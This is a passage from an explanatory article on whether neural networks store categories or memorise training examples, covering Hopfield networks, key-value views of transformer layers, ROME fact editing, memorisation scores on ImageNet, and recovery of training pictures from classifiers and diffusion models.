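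All these tests used toy networks or language models, not large image classifiers. The nearest case is *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), which studied one block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact image classifier. Its method decomposes gradients rather than the weights themselves. For each picture, it calculates how changing the block's weights would move the output towards or away from the output for another picture, then looks for a few directions of weight change that account for most of those effects.

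The search allowed up to 100 directions, but 40% of them went unused. The rest reproduced the slopes with an error of 23%. Some mainly affected pictures of particular animal faces, objects, colours or backgrounds, but many were hard to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues describe the results as primarily qualitative. The results give some sign that directions in a classifier's weights can match things people recognise, but nobody has used these methods to pick out a "tank" part in ResNet-50.

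### What does deleting the tank row remove?

A more direct way to look for a category is to delete weights and see whether the network can still recognise it. Setting ResNet-50's tank row to zero may not stop it from answering "tank", because a score of zero can still be the highest. In the small tank-and-truck network, the original tank has the features (1, 1, 0). With the tank row at zero, it scores 0 for tank and −1 for truck, so the network still calls it a tank with a probability of 0.73. To stop the label for certain, we have to remove its position from the list of outputs. ResNet-50 would then give every photograph of a tank some other label, perhaps "half-track".

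This deletion removes the network's output for tanks but leaves all 2,048 activations unchanged, including the features that distinguish tanks from trucks. Researchers can check what those activations contain with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. The deleted row was itself a classifier of this kind, so a probe trained on the same pictures should separate tanks from trucks about as well as the row did.

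Relearning provides another test. Suppose we give the small network a new tank row of zeros and train only that row. The first picture of a tank adds a fraction of (1, 1, 0) to it, so positive weights for tracks and a barrel return after one update. If we had also damaged the earlier layers so that they no longer detected tracks or barrels, the tank's features would be (0, 0, 0), each update would add nothing, and the row would never recover. Fast relearning in the last layer therefore shows that the earlier layers still hold useful features. If training can change every layer, fast relearning is weaker evidence, because training might be rebuilding lost features in the earlier layers.

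Bau and colleagues studied a scene classifier with an airplane neuron, which shows that a network can distinguish a category that never had a row in its output weights. In their ski-resort test, they switched off 20 neurons. This intervened earlier in the network than deleting a row would, but the test measured only the network's own answers. A new probe trained on the remaining 492 neurons might still have picked out ski resorts.

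Removing part of the middle of a network can cause errors that don't correspond to any one category. When Olah's team removed InceptionV1's detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right, and the direction an animal faces isn't one of the labels.

In the CSS experiment, a language model's ability to process CSS was similarly partly specific to CSS and partly shared with other text. Many of the 1,638 parts that process CSS are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not delete them all to remove only CSS. They looked instead for parts that were often active on CSS and rarely on anything else, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such parts damaged the model's predictions of CSS and left its predictions of other languages almost unchanged.

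Removal can also fail to find everything, because networks sometimes have several ways of doing the same task. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition may capture only some of them. Changing one kind of answer can also leave another intact. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) weakened a language model's link from Tiger Woods to golf, but the model could still name Woods as golf's most famous athlete. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) cites evidence that finding where a model carries a fact doesn't guarantee that a change there will edit the fact.

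None of these experiments removes an image category and then tests whether a probe or brief retraining can recover it. For tanks, that test would have to examine ResNet-50 layer by layer, because tanks might be unreadable after the last stage while detectors for tracks and barrels still work two stages earlier.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried rewiring, which is more demanding than removal because the network has to produce a specific new answer instead of just failing. Python programmers usually import two libraries, numpy and pandas, under the short names "np" and "pd". In a language model with 12 layers, they found parts specific to each completion. Deleting these parts erased both completions with almost no effect on other text. They then took two pairs of parts and swapped the directions that the parts in each pair write to, without changing the directions they read from. The model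 now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence that those weights link the names to their abbreviations. But the abbreviations are short, fixed sequences that the model had memorised, whereas a category such as "tank" has to cover photographs the network has never received.

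## Is recognising a different operation from remembering?

Some neural networks use the same weights and the same rule for both remembering and recognising. Completing "import numpy as" with "np" looks like remembering, and labelling an unfamiliar photograph of a tank looks like recognising. The simplest network that does both this way is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982.

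Each unit in this network has the value 1 or −1, and each pair of units shares a weight. To store a pattern, the program multiplies the two values in every pair and adds the product to that pair's weight. The table of all these products is the pattern's outer product with itself, so the finished weights are a sum of outer products, one per pattern. To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to a damaged version of it and then updates them one at a time. To update a unit, it multiplies each other unit's value by the weight the two share and adds up the results. A positive sum sets the unit to 1, a negative sum sets it to −1, and a sum of zero leaves it unchanged.

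Suppose we store two pictures of six pixels, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Picture A is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and picture B is (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1). The weights are then:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | – |

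Pixels 1 and 2 match in both pictures, so the weight between them is 2. Pixels 1 and 3 match in A but differ in B, so the two contributions cancel and the weight is 0. Dehghani (2026) stresses in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that no single weight in such a network contains a readable copy of a pattern.

If we turn the second pixel of picture A white, the sum for that pixel is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. The pixel turns black again and no others change, so the network recovers picture A. If we instead turn the first two pixels of picture A white, the network turns pixel 4 black and settles on (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1). We never stored this pattern, which is the negative of picture B.

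Larger networks can repair much more damage. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28% of one pattern, and the network restored it completely. After Hopfield's paper, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky derived a limit of about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or about 55 patterns in 400 units. Each additional pattern gives every unit a small random push, so these pushes outweigh the correct signal more often as patterns are added. A rough calculation gives each unit only a 0.4% chance of receiving the wrong sum at the limit. But each wrong unit disturbs the others, and beyond the limit the errors multiply until the network no longer recovers its patterns.

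Storing several pictures of the same kind of thing has a different effect from storing random patterns. Suppose the network stores three flawed copies of picture A, with pixel 1 white in the first, pixel 2 in the second and pixel 3 in the third. If we then give it the first copy exactly as stored, the sum for pixel 1 is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 1. The pixel turns black and the network settles on picture A, which it never stored. The learning rule only added up individual examples, but the network recalls their prototype. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) also reports that ordinary Hopfield networks can form prototypes.

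### From shared features to whole digits

In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) used this kind of memory to classify handwritten digits by treating the label as the missing part of a pattern. Their network therefore recognises a digit by the same operation it uses to complete a damaged memory. It has 784 units for the pixels and 10 for the possible labels. The program fixes the pixel units, updates the label units once, and picks the label with the highest value.

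The original network has too little capacity for this, so they changed how strongly each memory affects the result. The network measures the overlap between its current state and each memory by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products. It then raises each overlap to a power n and moves toward states that make the total large. The ordinary Hopfield network corresponds to n = 2. Suppose an input has an overlap of 10 with one memory and 3 with each of twenty others. With n = 2, the closest memory contributes 100 and the others 180 together. With n = 4, it contributes 10,000 and the others 1,620, so it outweighs them.

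Raising the power n also increases the number of patterns the network can store. Krotov and Hopfield stored 2,000 random patterns in 100 units and started the network from 10,000 random states. With n = 2 it could not reconstruct the patterns, but with n = 5 or more every run ended at one of the stored patterns.

For digits, they used 2,000 memories and 60,000 training images. The memories weren't copies of the images. They started as random numbers, and backpropagation adjusted them to reduce the classification error. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) lists the error rates on 10,000 new digits for four values of n:

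| Power n | Errors on new digits | What the memories look like |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51% | Patterns shared by several digits |
| 3 | 1.44% | Patterns shared by several digits |
| 20 | 1.61% | Many recognisable digits |
| 30 | 1.80% | Mostly whole digits or large parts of them |

At low powers, most memories supported three to five different digits, as expected of shared features such as a loop or a stroke. At n = 30, more than 40% supported a single digit, and for over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, one memory contributed far more to the decision than any other. So the same design can recognise digits by combining features or by finding the closest prototype, with error rates that differ by less than half a percentage point.

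Ordinary test images therefore reveal little about which method a network uses, but images designed to cause mistakes reveal more. In the 2017 work, the network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the digits that had been altered until a network with n = 2 or 3 misclassified them. But the n = 2 and n = 3 networks also misclassified images altered to fool the n = 30 network.

Krotov and Hopfield also showed that their one-step classifier is equivalent to a standard network with one layer of neurons between the pixels and the labels. The pixel part of each memory becomes a neuron's incoming weights, and the label part becomes its outgoing weights. A network that replaces negative activations with zero, as ResNet-50 does, corresponds to n = 2, the end of the scale where features dominate. But the equivalence doesn't cover networks with many layers, such as ResNet-50, whose last layer can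 still approach category averages through neural collapse.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied a similar idea to transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Leaving out biases, each one computes

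output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

where x is the incoming list of activations and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has a "key" k, its incoming weights, which determine what activates it. It also has a "value" v, its outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the output. Recognition and recall are two steps in the work of one neuron. Despite the name, keys and values are ordinary weights, unlike the entries in systems that keep examples in a separate store.

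Geva and colleagues examined 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model to find out what the keys recognise. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to descriptions of television shows that shared no particular wording. The keys store patterns rather than individual sentences, although the students saw only each neuron's strongest examples. *MemoryLLM* (2026) criticises such analyses for depending on an extensive search through examples after training.

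The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction of the next word, then compared it with the actual next word after the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched up to 3.5% of the time in later layers. That is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still didn't predict the word. The neurons also work in groups. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

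Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found that training fits each neuron's two sets of weights to each other. When they shuffled the outgoing weights among the neurons and resumed training, the outgoing weights changed to fit their new incoming ones. In their largest model, 83% of the neurons had outgoing weights that pointed against their incoming ones, so an active neuron tended to weaken the signal that had activated it. This supports the idea that each neuron joins a recognising part to a responding part, though few neurons affected the next word directly and most acted through later layers.

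A layer can also be written as a memory of whole examples, much as Domingos rewrote an entire network. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses the training examples to do this for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a trained feed-forward layer exactly as a sum over inputs, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. But the proof uses the layer's own outputs as the stored answers, so it works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including inputs that were not in the training data. The formula alone therefore can't show which examples a layer has memorised.

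### Changing a single fact

If a feed-forward layer works as a memory, researchers should be able to replace one entry. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle.

They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves such facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the program saves all the activations. In the second, the program adds noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the third, it keeps the noise but restores the saved activations at one position in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activations carry information about the fact.

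Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

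They then edited one of these layers with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME uses the activations that "Space Needle" produces inside the layer as the key, and searches for an output that would make the model answer "Paris". It then adds one outer product to the layer's outgoing weights so that the key produces that output. This is the same kind of change that stores a pattern in a Hopfield network.

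In a simple version with two neurons, suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and its output has to change by d. Adding the outer product of d and (1, 0) to the weights makes that change. It doesn't affect the output for a subject with the key (0, 1), but it changes the output for one with the key (0.8, 0.6) by 0.8d. ROME reduces such side effects by using statistics on the keys that ordinary text produces.

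Meng and colleagues edited 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After editing, the model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary retraining on the new fact also changed the answer, but lowered this figure to 40.4%. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, so the change had spread beyond the edited sentence. But the edits only worked in one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

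These results may be weaker evidence than they look that the edited layer had stored the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, trying each fact at nine different layers. Edits did not work better at the layers where causal tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

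Part of the reason is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, tasks where knowing the location should have helped most. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

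Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact.

Later studies complicate the findings about both location and editing. *SCAN* (2026) traced 1,000 facts in two newer models, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and found two peaks, one in the early layers and one in the middle-to-late layers. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert thousands of facts at once, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes how repeated edits gradually disturb unrelated behaviour and eventually cause severe forgetting. *ALOE* (2026) cites evidence that edits alter other facts about the same subject and don't carry over to facts that follow from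 the new one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which edits that worked on the original prompt succeeded less often with natural questions and free-form answers.

Garcia and colleagues avoided some of these problems by replacing a whole feed-forward layer with a new one built to store the edited set of facts. In their small-scale test, this changed the intended facts almost perfectly, while earlier methods scored as low as 30% when they had to change a tenth of the set. The method works because it doesn't require finding the weights that belong to one fact.

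### Prototypes and exemplars in people

Psychologists similarly dispute whether people recognise a thing as a member of a category by comparing it with a prototype or with exemplars they remember. Most people judge a robin to be more birdlike than a chicken. A prototype theorist would say this is because the robin is closer to the typical bird. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) gives the exemplar theorist's explanation, that the robin resembles more of the birds a person remembers.

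The judgement about the robin fits both theories, and sometimes their predictions are the same. Suppose someone remembers three tanks with the features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), standing for tracks, barrel and wheels, and sees a vehicle with (1, 0.8, 0.1). If we measure similarity by multiplying corresponding features and adding the products, the vehicle scores 1.8, 1 and 0.8 against the three tanks, an average of 1.2. The average tank is (0.67, 0.67, 0), against which the vehicle also scores 1.2. With this measure, the two calculations always give the same result, so no experiment on the person's answers could distinguish the theories.

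The theories can make different predictions if similarity falls off steeply with distance. Suppose half the members of a category are 2 metres long and the other half 10 metres. An object 6 metres long is exactly the average length but isn't close to any remembered member. If people reject it, that counts against a single prototype. A prototype theorist can reply that people have formed a prototype for each size, but with enough prototypes the theory becomes hard to distinguish from remembering every member. Experiments can rule out particular versions of each theory more easily than either approach as a whole.

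A psychologist who could observe only the small Hopfield network's responses would find that it recalls picture A, the average, better than any of the flawed copies it was given. That would look like evidence of abstraction, although the learning rule only added up the copies.

Houghton and Kapatsinski describe a third group of theories, in which people form abstractions from individual examples and keep both. They trace part of this idea to a 1986 network by Rumelhart and McClelland that learned the past tenses of English verbs. The same weights encoded the general rule and the frequencies of particular verbs, with no clear boundary between them.

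### A memoriser that appears to learn categories first

Researchers can also watch a language model as it learns. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed the language model GPT-2 small as it learned groups of verbs, such as "give" and "sell" in one group and "go" and "walk" in another. They measured when the model's predictions after a verb became more like those for its own group than those for the other, and when the verbs within a group began to differ from each other. The groups separated first, by about 50 training steps in two of the cases. A simple program that counted words in the same text showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction plays a key role in how language models learn.

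Houghton and Kapatsinski tested whether the order of these two events really reveals abstraction. They simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner keeps a separate record for every verb, shares nothing between verbs and has no representation of groups. It estimates the probability that a word will follow a verb as

(times the word has followed the verb + k) / (words seen after the verb + 1,000k)

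where 1,000 is the size of the vocabulary and k controls how cautious the learner is. If k is 0.001, a word that follows a verb once immediately gets a probability of about 0.5. If k is 1, it gets about 0.002, and the estimate changes much more slowly.

They ran each version on many sets of artificial verbs, using the same two measurements as Jian and Manning:

| k | Groups separate first | Individual verbs differ first |
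|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% |

In the remaining runs, the two events happened at the same time or one of them never happened. An idealised learner with no random variation separated the groups first in 85% of runs. So a pure memoriser can produce the pattern that Jian and Manning took as evidence of abstraction, if it updates its estimates slowly enough.

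A difference between the two tests helps explain this. To pass the group test, a verb only has to be closer to its own group than to the other, even if all the differences are tiny. The test for individual verbs requires the differences to reach a fixed size. A learner that changes little after each word therefore passes the group test long before the individual test, while one that changes a lot passes the individual test almost at once because of whichever words happened to come first.

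The simulations undermine the inference from the order of learning, but they don't show that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim they do. The artificial learners are much more limited than a real network. For a verb that never appeared in training, they can only give every word the same probability, whereas a network that shares weights between verbs may do better. A test with new verbs could therefore distinguish GPT-2 from these memorisers, but it couldn't rule out exemplar theories in general, because an exemplar model can handle a new verb by comparing it with remembered ones.

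A similar abstraction-first order has appeared in an image generator. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) trained a memory for one image in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a network that generates pictures from text. Partway through training, the output matched descriptions of what the image showed, and the network reproduced the image itself only later. Since the generator had already learned from many pictures, its existing categories may have supplied the early, general version. But the experiment shows that a network can pass through an abstract stage while its only new task is to memorise one picture.

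Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether a network's knowledge of a category can be separated from its knowledge of the category's members. To learn how people use "give", a model has to learn many things that are also true of "sell", so part of what it knows about the individual verb is knowledge of the group. Similarly, most of what a network learns from one photograph of a tank may apply to other tanks. To find out what the network learned only from that photograph, researchers can retrain it without the photograph and check whether its answer changes.

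## How many training pictures does a network memorise, and can they be recovered?

Retraining a network without one photograph can show whether it had memorised that photograph's label. A cruder test shows whether networks can memorise the labels of a whole training set. Researchers replace every label with one drawn at random, so one picture of a tank might be labelled "teapot" and another "goldfish". This is an extreme case of label noise, the deliberate mislabelling of training pictures. Nothing in the pictures predicts the random labels, so the network can only get them right by memorising them.

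Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, so guessing would get 10% right. They kept the settings they had used for the true labels.

| Network | Training pictures right, random labels | New pictures right, random labels | New pictures right, true labels |
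|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 neurons | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

With the true labels, all three networks also got every training picture right, so training error is as poor a guide for neural networks as for nearest neighbour. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

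The experiment shows that networks can memorise their labels, but it doesn't show that they do so when the labels make sense. The labels also take up little room, since those in CIFAR-10 come to about a tenth of a bit for each of the small Inception's 1.65 million weights.

Even networks trained on random labels learn something about the pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training could help a network later learn real labels on different pictures. In other cases it hindered that learning, because the later layers had become too specialised.

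### Patterns first, exceptions later

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared how small networks learn real and random data. The researchers trained a network for a single pass through the data, starting from 100 different random initialisations. With real pictures, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random noise in place of the pictures, all the examples were about equally hard. If the network memorised each example separately, the real pictures should also have been equally hard, so the network probably learned the easy ones through patterns they shared with others.

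Adding examples also lengthened training much more when the data contained noise. A network can apply some of what it has learned from other trucks to a new photograph of a truck, but it has to memorise a square of random pixels. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) adds that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

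Arpit and colleagues also found that methods such as switching off random neurons during training could make a network worse at fitting random data without hurting its results on real pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, object that this doesn't show memorisation is useless, because those networks still memorised many of the random labels and fitted the real training pictures almost perfectly. Finding out whether memorisation helps requires measuring it for individual pictures.

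### A memorisation score for one photograph

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined such a measure:

memorisation = chance of the right label with the picture in the training set − chance with it left out

The chances are calculated over repeated training runs that start from different random weights. Suppose 95% of the networks trained on a photograph of a tank under a tarpaulin label it correctly, but only 10% of those trained without it do. Its score is the difference, 0.85. For an ordinary tank in a field, the figures might be 99% and 98%, giving a score of 0.01. Networks trained on both pictures label both well, but they needed to memorise only the one with the tarpaulin.

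The average score in a training set equals accuracy on training pictures minus accuracy on new ones. If a method gets 100% of its training pictures right and 76% of new ones, the average score is about 0.24.

The score concerns the label, not the picture. Duplicates can also hide memorisation. If the collection contains two copies of the tarpaulin photograph, the network can still learn the label from one when the other is removed, so both copies score close to zero.

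### Why rare pictures are worth memorising

Feldman argues that a classifier has to memorise some labels to be as accurate as possible. Suppose only one of ImageNet's 1,300 or so tank photographs shows a tank under a tarpaulin. If such scenes make up one in a thousand tank photographs, more will turn up later, and memorising this one should help the classifier recognise them. But the picture might be an oddity that never recurs, or a haystack mislabelled as a tank. It is impossible to tell which from one picture, so a method that ignores all one-offs also loses the useful ones. Memorising an oddity does little harm, because hardly anything like it will appear again.

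To estimate how much ignoring them would increase errors, Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of picture, where the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 pictures, about 17% would be the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible method would have an error rate of about 15%, and the rate for a method that fitted the training pictures poorly would be about 7 percentage points higher.

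The argument assumes that a network can't work out the label of a rare kind from the other kinds. If the tarpaulin leaves the tracks showing, the network may be able to label the covered tank from what it learned on ordinary tanks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, questions how far the theory applies to typical collections and warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of rare features.

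Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can affect the result. On pictures of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training of the same model. This fits the theory, but these methods usually also add random noise to training, which could itself lower accuracy.

### A third of ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. Each picture was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so they could compare the two groups. Leaving out each picture in turn and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

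About 32% of the pictures, or roughly 410,000, scored 0.3 or more. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures scored above 0.25. Pictures with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Training on only 70% of a collection leaves fewer similar pictures to support each one, so the scores are probably a little higher than they would be for the full set.

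Retraining without the memorised third of ImageNet lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when the same number of pictures was removed at random. The memorised pictures therefore improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones, but a network trained without them was still nearly as accurate as one trained on the full set.

The benefit of memorisation was easier to find in individual cases. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which memorising a training picture raised the network's chance of classifying a particular test picture correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 of the 50,000 test pictures. For 1,298 of those test pictures, only one training picture had such a large effect.

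CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs. When the researchers removed the training pictures in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss was on the 888 new pictures in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is good evidence for Feldman's theory, because the memorised pictures helped the network classify a few very similar pictures and hardly any others.

Some of the effect comes from how people collected the pictures. The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these were similar-looking pictures from different sources. In such cases, the network generalises to one picture by memorising another, much as an exemplar theory would predict. The scores don't identify which weights do the memorising.

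### How many bits can a weight hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. If a model has information about a string, a program can use the model's predictions to write the string in fewer bits. The researchers added up the bits saved over all the strings. As they trained on more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

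Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra digits held nothing useful. Models trained on ordinary text memorised until they were full. When trained on still more text, they memorised less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns.

As a rough illustration, if each of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights could store 3.6 bits, the network would have room for about 72 bits, or 9 bytes, per ImageNet training picture. If it used all of that capacity for photographs compressed to 10 kilobytes each, it could hold about 1,150 of them, whereas the file containing its weights is large enough for about 10,000.

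The figure of 3.6 bits per weight may not apply to image classifiers, and it varies even among language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for facts. At these two rates, ResNet-50 could store about 16 or 40 bits per picture, so even the lowest estimate leaves room for every label.

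### Recovering pictures from a classifier

Researchers have recovered training pictures from the weights of very small classifiers. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained a network with three layers of weights to tell animals from vehicles, using 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. They ran a million passes through the pictures. For networks like this one, theory predicts that very long training brings the weights close to a particular sum, up to an overall scale:

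weights ≈ λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the list of slopes for training picture i, one for each weight. The label yᵢ is 1 or −1, and λᵢ is a non-negative coefficient. Unlike Domingos's formula, which also adds up slopes, this one needs only the final weights.

Haim and colleagues started with random pixels and random coefficients, calculated the weights that the formula would give, and adjusted the pixels and coefficients to bring those weights closer to the real ones. They recovered dozens of the 500 pictures, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. Displaying the first layer's weights directly as images gave at most three or four that resembled a training picture.

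The method can recover only pictures near the boundary between the two categories, because all the others have a coefficient of zero in the sum. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, tested this by changing the number of categories. With 500 training pictures, they recovered 40 from a two-category network and 101 from a ten-category one. They attribute this to more pictures lying near a boundary when there are more categories. The ten-category network classified only 32% of new pictures correctly, which is poor by practical standards.

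Recovery becomes harder as the training set grows, partly because every colour value in the set is an unknown and each weight provides only one equation. Haim's network had about 4.1 million weights for 1.5 million colour values, whereas ResNet-50 has one weight for about every 7,500 colour values in its training set. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) finds that recovery starts to work when the number of weights roughly exceeds the number of values to recover. However, it counted only the last layer's weights for ResNets, and its experiments used very few pictures.

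*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) shows that simpler data can lower the requirement. Photographs are much simpler than random pixels, so the count for ResNet-50 is pessimistic. But a gap of 7,500 is very large, and ResNet-50 also trains for only about 120 passes, with random crops and flips. The largest training set in this line of work had 5,000 pictures (*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, 2023).

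Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many false training sets can satisfy the same conditions, some of them very different from the real one. The two partial tanks that produced the same tank row as one complete tank are a small example of this. In the paper's experiments, exact copies of training examples appeared only by chance.

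They also found that longer training made recovery harder, whereas Haim and colleagues had found that it improved the results. This disagreement is unresolved. Haim and colleagues identified their successes by comparing the candidates with the real training pictures. Someone with only the weights would find it harder to tell a recovered photograph from a false one.

### Image generators that reproduce their training pictures

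An image generator can reproduce a picture from its training data. Most of the evidence for this comes from diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it in many small steps, usually guided by a written description.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator with 890 million weights trained on 160 million pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Different random noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical results, which would suggest memorisation.

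Of the 350,000 training pictures, the generator reproduced 94 closely enough to pass a strict test of pixel distance. Checking by eye raised the total to 109, or about one in 3,200. Most of these had at least 100 copies in the training set, although the choice of captions favoured duplicated pictures.

The researchers used similar methods on other generators:

| Generator | Training pictures targeted | Reproduced |
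|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |
| 16 small models together | All of CIFAR-10 | 1,280 |

Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, reproduced 2.3% of its targets, which were the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. This rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because Stable Diffusion's targets were the top 350,000, a less extreme selection. The unusual pictures are a fairer comparison, and Imagen reproduced more of those too. The pictures recovered from CIFAR-10 make up about 2.5% of the collection. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that that result relied on several models and on having the training set to search for matches.

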